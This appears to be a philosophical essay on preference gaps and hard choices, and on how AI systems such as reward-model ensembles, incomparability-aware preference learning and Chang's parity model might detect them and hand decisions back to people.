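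The agent with two offers gave no such instruction and had no preference for the chatbot to override. The most convincing objection in her case is that employer A used the chatbot to decide what she would come to want, when that was hers to decide. This objection holds even if B isn't better, she never secretly wanted it, and she is glad of the result. It also explains why nothing seems wrong if she comes to favour a job because its offer letter happened to arrive first, even though this may influence her just as much.

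## Ways for an AI system to represent and handle missing preferences

Before a careers chatbot can leave a decision to the agent with two job offers, it has to recognise that she has no preference between them. Wang distinguishes the Identification Problem, which is to recognise a preference gap, from the Resolution Problem, which is to settle it by deliberating. Wang thinks current AI agents can solve neither, though the Identification Problem looks easier.

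### Why the usual measures miss a gap

Most systems reduce everything that matters to one number, which can rank two jobs or tie them but can't show that a preference between them is missing. Reward models do this even when they combine many people's judgements, as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes. Similarly, the planning software in a self-driving car combines safety, comfort and progress into a total cost, using weights that engineers set through tests, and takes the trajectory with the lowest total.

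Some systems keep the considerations separate and produce a Pareto front. An option is on the front unless some rival is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Jobs A and B are both on it because A pays better and B is more interesting. Both would stay on it if A's pay score rose to 10, which would make the agent prefer A at every weight she accepts, or if her weight on pay were exactly 0.5, which would make her indifferent. In Wang's most extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both on the front. The front shows that two considerations conflict, but not whether the agent has a way to settle it.

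A third idea is to look for missing preferences where the system is uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty and is higher for a 50–50 split in the system's probabilities than for 90–10. Wang objects that an even split can come from ignorance or indifference as well as from a gap. A gap can also produce an uneven split. A system trained on the pickers, who took whichever offer letter was on top, would be 75% confident that the next picker will take A, though none of them prefers A. Asking more questions could help if the system doesn't know the agent's weight, but not if her values leave a range of weights open.

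Chatbots are a less clear case because they can call a choice hard and explain why. Wang replies that a chatbot recommending Lisbon over Barcelona isn't choosing a holiday for itself, and that at best it could learn to predict which choices people find hard. But a good prediction might be enough for an adviser, because the person choosing needs to be told that her choice may have no right answer, and the chatbot can do that without facing the choice itself. The obstacle is that very little training data records which choices are like this.

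The most convincing reason Wang gives for why the problem matters is what he calls the blockage problem. Suppose every expert on ethics agreed about which values an AI system should follow, and was certain that efficiency and fairness have no exact exchange rate. A developer would still have to enter exact weights, so the system would rank options that all the experts leave unranked. Wang also thinks people would distrust a system that never treats a choice as hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had decided easily. This second reason is weaker because, as Wang admits, people have long relied on ordinary software that never treats any choice as hard.

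### Several reward models that have to agree

Wang suggests using an ensemble of reward models that differ slightly in the weights they use. The system has a preference only when all the models agree. Wang bases this on Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible rankings, with each model representing one ranking. In the example of the two jobs, three models might put weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on pay.

| Choice | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | If the majority decided | If all must agree |
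|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | Tie | A | Tie | Gap |
| A with the modest raise, or B | B | A | A | A | Gap |
| A with its pay score raised to 10, or B | A | A | A | A | Prefers A |
| A, or an identical offer | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie | Indifferent |

Engineers normally combine the models in an ensemble by voting to get the most accurate answer, but voting would hide the gap in the second row. Wang's rule preserves the gap, so it passes the small-improvement test. Robust optimisation is a similar, established method for making decisions that hold up across a range of possible weights, but Wang points out that it assumes one of those weights is correct, though unknown.

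The ensemble works only if its weights come from a suitable source. If a developer trained several reward models on the same answers from different random starting points, the models would disagree most where data were scarce. Their disagreement would measure ignorance, which more data would reduce.

A system could instead ask the agent where her preferences begin and end. If A's pay score is p, A beats B by p − 5 on pay and loses by 3 on interest. The jobs are level at weight w when (p − 5)w = 3(1 − w), so

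w = 3 / (p − 2)

If she says she would definitely take A at any pay score above 9.5 and definitely take B at any score below 7, the formula gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the scores are right, these two answers are enough to recover the whole range of weights. But she may not know exactly where her limits are, and the first salary the system mentions could shift them.

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, expect parity to be harder for machines than this. Because parity isn't transitive, they think a system would need data about pairs of options, just as it couldn't work out who loves whom from facts about each person separately. The ensemble suggests they are too pessimistic. Each model scores each job separately, yet the system has gaps between B and both versions of A, and clearly prefers A with the raise to plain A. Chang would object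 that parity is not a spread of weights. According to Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Ruth Chang, DPhil*, her own model uses approximate differences and quotients and aims to make such comparisons computable without standard decision theory.

Laitinen and Sahlgren also warn that differences in value often don't match differences in the facts, and this applies to any such system. A first car is very useful, but a tenth adds almost nothing. The ensemble varies only the weights, so if all three models treated each extra pound of salary as equally valuable, they could all wrongly rank A as better.

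The rule also doesn't specify what to do when the models disagree. A system that picked at random in those cases could end up with a worse job after a series of swaps, unless it followed something like Thornley's rule and remembered the offers it had turned down. Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual proposal, doesn't test whether it is feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model.

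### Learning from people who answer "incomparable"

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, include missing preferences in the training data. A person compares two courses of action and can say that the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Drago and colleagues treat answers of "incomparable" as informative because they show where a person's objectives conflict, whereas developers usually discard comparisons that people decline to make.

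Their model gives each option a score on several dimensions. With two dimensions, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the amounts by which the first option beats the second on each. Every possible answer gets a number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number:

- first option better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- second option better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- equivalent: α
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

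Here α and β represent how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ represents how sensitive she is to conflict. She becomes likely to answer "incomparable" when each option is better on one of the two dimensions.

This looks open to Wang's objection that conflict between objectives is not the same as a gap. Whether it is depends on what the dimensions stand for. The table gives the probability that the model assigns to "incomparable" when someone compares A with B, first if the dimensions are pay and interest, and then if they are the agent's overall scores at weights of 0.4 and 0.6. (It assumes that γ and α are 0.5, β is 0, and a tenth of a point counts as one unit.)

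| A's pay score | Her actual attitude | Dimensions are pay and interest | Dimensions are overall scores at 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Gap | Over 99% | 95% |
| 8.5 | Gap | Over 99% | 88% |
| 10 | Prefers A | Over 99% | 1% |

On the first reading, the model wrongly predicts that she will call the jobs incomparable even after the large raise. On the second, it predicts all three answers correctly, because an option that beats B on both dimensions is ahead at every admissible weight. The system infers the dimensions from people's answers, so it could in principle arrive at the second reading. But Drago and colleagues assume that the developer knows the objectives and tells the person about them. Someone who has just heard that speed and safety both matter might answer "incomparable" whenever the two conflict, even if she has a preference.

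The extra answer also makes the model harder to fit. When a system learns from ordinary comparisons, its error plotted against the difference in score forms a bowl with one lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more dimensions, no model that treats the four answers sensibly can keep this shape for all of them. They also prove limits on how far the learned answers can differ from the true ones. Their analysis covers people who say "incomparable" because their objectives conflict, not because the question is unclear.

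A system trained this way learns several rewards. Standard methods then find courses of action that no alternative beats on every reward, but someone or something still has to choose among them.

### Handing the choice back

Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, argued that AI designers wrongly assume that values already exist for a system to find. If people create some of their values by committing, watching their behaviour won't fully reveal those values. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes that machines should recognise when options are on a par and then ask a person. This would add a specific trigger for involving people to existing forms of human oversight, such as approving an autonomous weapon's attack beforehand or setting the weights an algorithm uses.

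Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to build simple versions of such a system. In recruitment, it would work like this:

1. The system compares candidates using criteria that people have programmed.
2. It flags a comparison as a hard choice.
3. The hiring committee clarifies which values matter most in this case and decides.
4. The committee's answer also changes how the algorithm makes later comparisons.

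The team is also developing an app for personal decisions. It would work out whether a choice is hard, go through the values involved and invite the user to commit to something.

In the last step of the recruitment example, a system can wrongly treat a commitment about one job as a general view about money. Suppose it has recorded the agent's commitment to job A's financial security as a weight of 0.63 on pay. Later she gets a third offer, job C, with a pay score of 4 and an interest score of 8. Her own range of weights leaves a gap between C and B, because C leads by 6.4 to 6.2 at a weight of 0.4 and B leads by 5.8 to 5.6 at 0.6. At the recorded weight of 0.63, the system would put B ahead by about 5.7 to 5.5 and wouldn't ask her. It therefore has to record what she committed to and let her withdraw it.

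Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's view that predicting what a person will commit to, instead of asking her, can't replace the commitment, because her values change only if she actually makes it. In a February 2026 interview for Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, Chang compared an AI system that decides for people to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. This is a good reason not to let an algorithm choose someone's career, but a weak one against letting it choose between two delivery routes, where nobody's identity is at stake.

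A system must also have a reason to ask. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* studies a model in which a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a person. If the person is fully rational, the robot always leaves her in control. If her rationality is limited, it does so only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants. The same can be true of a fully rational person with preference gaps, because forced choices make her look less rational than she is.

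For example, a system that gives pay a weight of exactly 0.5 scores A with the modest raise at 6.25 and B at 6. If the agent picks a weight at random from her range, she will take A only 69% of the time. The system calculates that letting her decide will score about 6.17 on average, which is lower than the 6.25 from choosing A for her. But choosing B would not be a mistake by her own standards. A system that can't represent gaps may therefore stop asking people in just the cases where Chang thinks it should ask.

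### Whether hard choices set a limit on AI

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, accepts Chang's account and draws a stronger conclusion, that some decisions are beyond AI altogether. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning requires an objective function that reduces success to a single number.
2. No single number can represent options that are on a par.
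3. Settling a choice between such options requires someone to create a reason by committing.
4. Only agents can do that.
5. So AI systems cannot settle hard choices, and people should not ask them to.

The first two steps don't show that AI systems can't represent hard choices. Each model in Wang's ensemble has a single-number objective, but the set of models can still represent a gap in preferences. The limit therefore depends on steps 3 and 4. Raz would reject step 3, because he thinks people can rationally take any eligible option without creating a reason. If he is right, a machine that does the same hasn't skipped anything that rational choice requires.

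Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring algorithms. Researchers have defined fairness in more than twenty ways. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women who apply are qualified, and an algorithm recommends exactly the qualified applicants. The algorithm is fair if fairness means giving qualified men and women the same chance, but unfair if it means recommending the same share of men and women. Goodman infers that some definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before they can build the algorithm.

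Two definitions can conflict without being on a par. One might be better for hiring surgeons and the other for allocating school places. Still, Goodman is right that someone must choose a definition before the algorithm can apply it, and that a developer who keeps the software's default setting has drifted into a moral decision.

Wang agrees with Goodman and Chang that current systems overlook hard choices but makes four criticisms of their work:

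- They don't engage closely enough with particular technologies. Goodman discusses two kinds of machine learning and wrote before ChatGPT, and Chang doesn't say which kind of AI she means.
- They don't explain why a machine should have to recognise hard choices when people never asked this of older software.
- They define hard choices in terms of reasons, and machines don't respond to reasons. A self-driving car may reliably avoid pedestrians without understanding why it should.
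- They offer no constructive proposal.

The first criticism is fair. The second is less fair, because Chang does answer it: a system that chooses for people should match their values, and some of their options are on a par. The third also seems not to apply to Chang's scheme, in which the person has to respond to reasons and the machine only has to detect when her reasons don't settle the matter. The Oxford project, though small, partly answers the fourth.

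### Whether a robot or its designer could commit

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a robot facing a hard choice by itself can't make the commitment, because it has no will of its own and nobody owes its decisions the respect they owe a person's. It can choose an option, but this doesn't create a reason the way a promise does.

They don't think designers can do it in advance either. A designer could program a robot always to choose A over B, but then the robot wouldn't recognise that the choice was hard, and a small change in the options would produce a new hard choice. Suppose the designer gives A a bonus of 0.8, enough to put it ahead at every weight. If B's interest score then rises from 7 to 8, the preference is missing again, because B leads by 6.8 to 6.4 at a weight of 0.4 and A leads by 7.2 to 6.2 at 0.6.

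Designers may also lack the standing to decide. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare them to the builder of a faulty voting machine, who has power over the result but no right to determine it. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that users could make the commitment themselves by controlling the robot in real time, as when a delivery robot stops and phones its owner, but the robot is then no longer fully autonomous.

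They may be asking too much of users. On Chang's account, people can commit to things long before a particular choice arises, so the agent could commit to financial security in general and tell a system to act on it. Laitinen and Sahlgren say that customisable settings can't cover every future case, and neither would her instruction, but it would let the system handle some cases without phoning her.

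Wang considers letting AI systems settle hard choices by changing their own objectives. To settle a choice as Sartre's student might, a system would have to change what it cares about while deliberating. Wang doesn't count random selection, or switching to a single reward model, as settling a choice, because the system would still have no preference of its own. He knows of no technology that lets a system change what it cares about in this way. Some systems can already modify their own rewards, but only within limits and for purposes that people set.

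Wang is unsure whether anyone should build such a system. It might come to pursue goals its users reject, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves. The main argument for building one is that it would be more accountable than a system that picks at random, whose choice doesn't follow from anything about the system. But as Wang says, most philosophers doubt that anyone should hold an AI system responsible at all. A company can also answer for its decision about when its system may pick at random, which weakens the argument further.

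### Building a preference by stated rules

Goodman and the researcher Stuart Armstrong agree that observing people's behaviour isn't enough to infer their preferences, but for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann hold that an observer also needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Goodman's reason is that people's preferences may not be determined until they choose. Both could be right, and Armstrong's later work accepts that human preferences are often incomplete and contradictory.

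In a 2019 research agenda on synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function, Armstrong proposed that developers complete those preferences openly. A system would collect what he calls partial preferences, the limited comparisons people make in their own heads, such as preferring more pay when everything else is the same. It would combine these by stated rules, guided where possible by the person's views about her own preferences, and the rules would fill in whatever she had left open. The result is partly constructed. Armstrong accepts this because he wants a utility function that is good enough to act on and doesn't assume that a true one exists.

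For the two jobs, one rule might take the middle of her admissible range, and the modest raise would then put A ahead. Another rule might give more weight to whichever consideration she feels more strongly about. If that gave pay a weight of 0.45, B would stay just ahead even with A's raise, by 6.1 to 6.03. Her attitudes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the rule.

This has practical advantages over Chang's approach. It gives existing systems the single score they need, works at any speed and doesn't require the person to be available. It also makes the arbitrary step explicit, so critics can examine it, whereas an engineer who adjusts a car's weights until the test drives look right may not notice making an arbitrary choice. The disadvantage is that the score doesn't show what she wanted and what the rule supplied. A developer could reduce this problem by storing the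 original range with the chosen weight. The system could then use the weight for small or urgent decisions and return to the range for important ones.

### When asking is worth the cost

A self-driving car's planner chooses a trajectory many times a second. If it made ten choices a second and handed the hard ones to the driver, it would interrupt the driver six times a minute even if only 1% were hard. Wang says that handing over every hard choice would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous, and expects similar problems in automated trading, healthcare and military uses.

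Chang says that tossing a coin in a hard choice is never "intrinsically" permissible, meaning permissible because of how the options compare. She contrasts this with extrinsic grounds, such as saving time. By her distinction, a car that has half a second to choose between two equally safe lanes may be allowed to pick arbitrarily. Laitinen and Sahlgren go further by suggesting that treating all the options in a hard choice as good enough might be the simpler solution, though they leave the idea for further study. They add that a robot must still recognise which choices are hard to do this safely.

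Even when a decision isn't urgent, a system may have too many questions to ask. For example, 200 job applicants form 19,900 pairs. If 5% of the pairs were on a par, a system that flagged each one would ask the hiring committee 995 questions. It could ask far fewer by comparing only the candidates with a realistic chance of the job, but even then a tired committee might start clicking whichever name came first.

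People can avoid some of this by deciding on a rule rather than on each case. Wang describes research on how far donated livers should travel in the United States. Sharing them over longer distances helps the sickest patients but increases transport time and risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies for automatically ranking patients whenever a liver became available. They identified the policies that no other policy beat on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among them. People still make the trade-off, but nobody has to deliberate while a liver is waiting. This approach suits public services that have to treat similar cases alike. It is less suited to the agent with two offers, who may never face a similar choice again.

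Even when a system asks the right person about the right choice, she may drift. Someone who wants to close the app may accept the first commitment it suggests. In the interview with Cherwell, Chang called drifting a shame, but she doesn't think it is irrational, so a system can't treat it as an error to correct. It can still avoid recording a commitment the person didn't make. If she only clicks on job A, the system should accept that she is taking job A and leave her range of weights unchanged. If she says that financial security should count in future decisions too, the system has reason to record a commitment. It should check with her again before relying on that commitment for anything important, because she may only have been agreeing with the app's wording.
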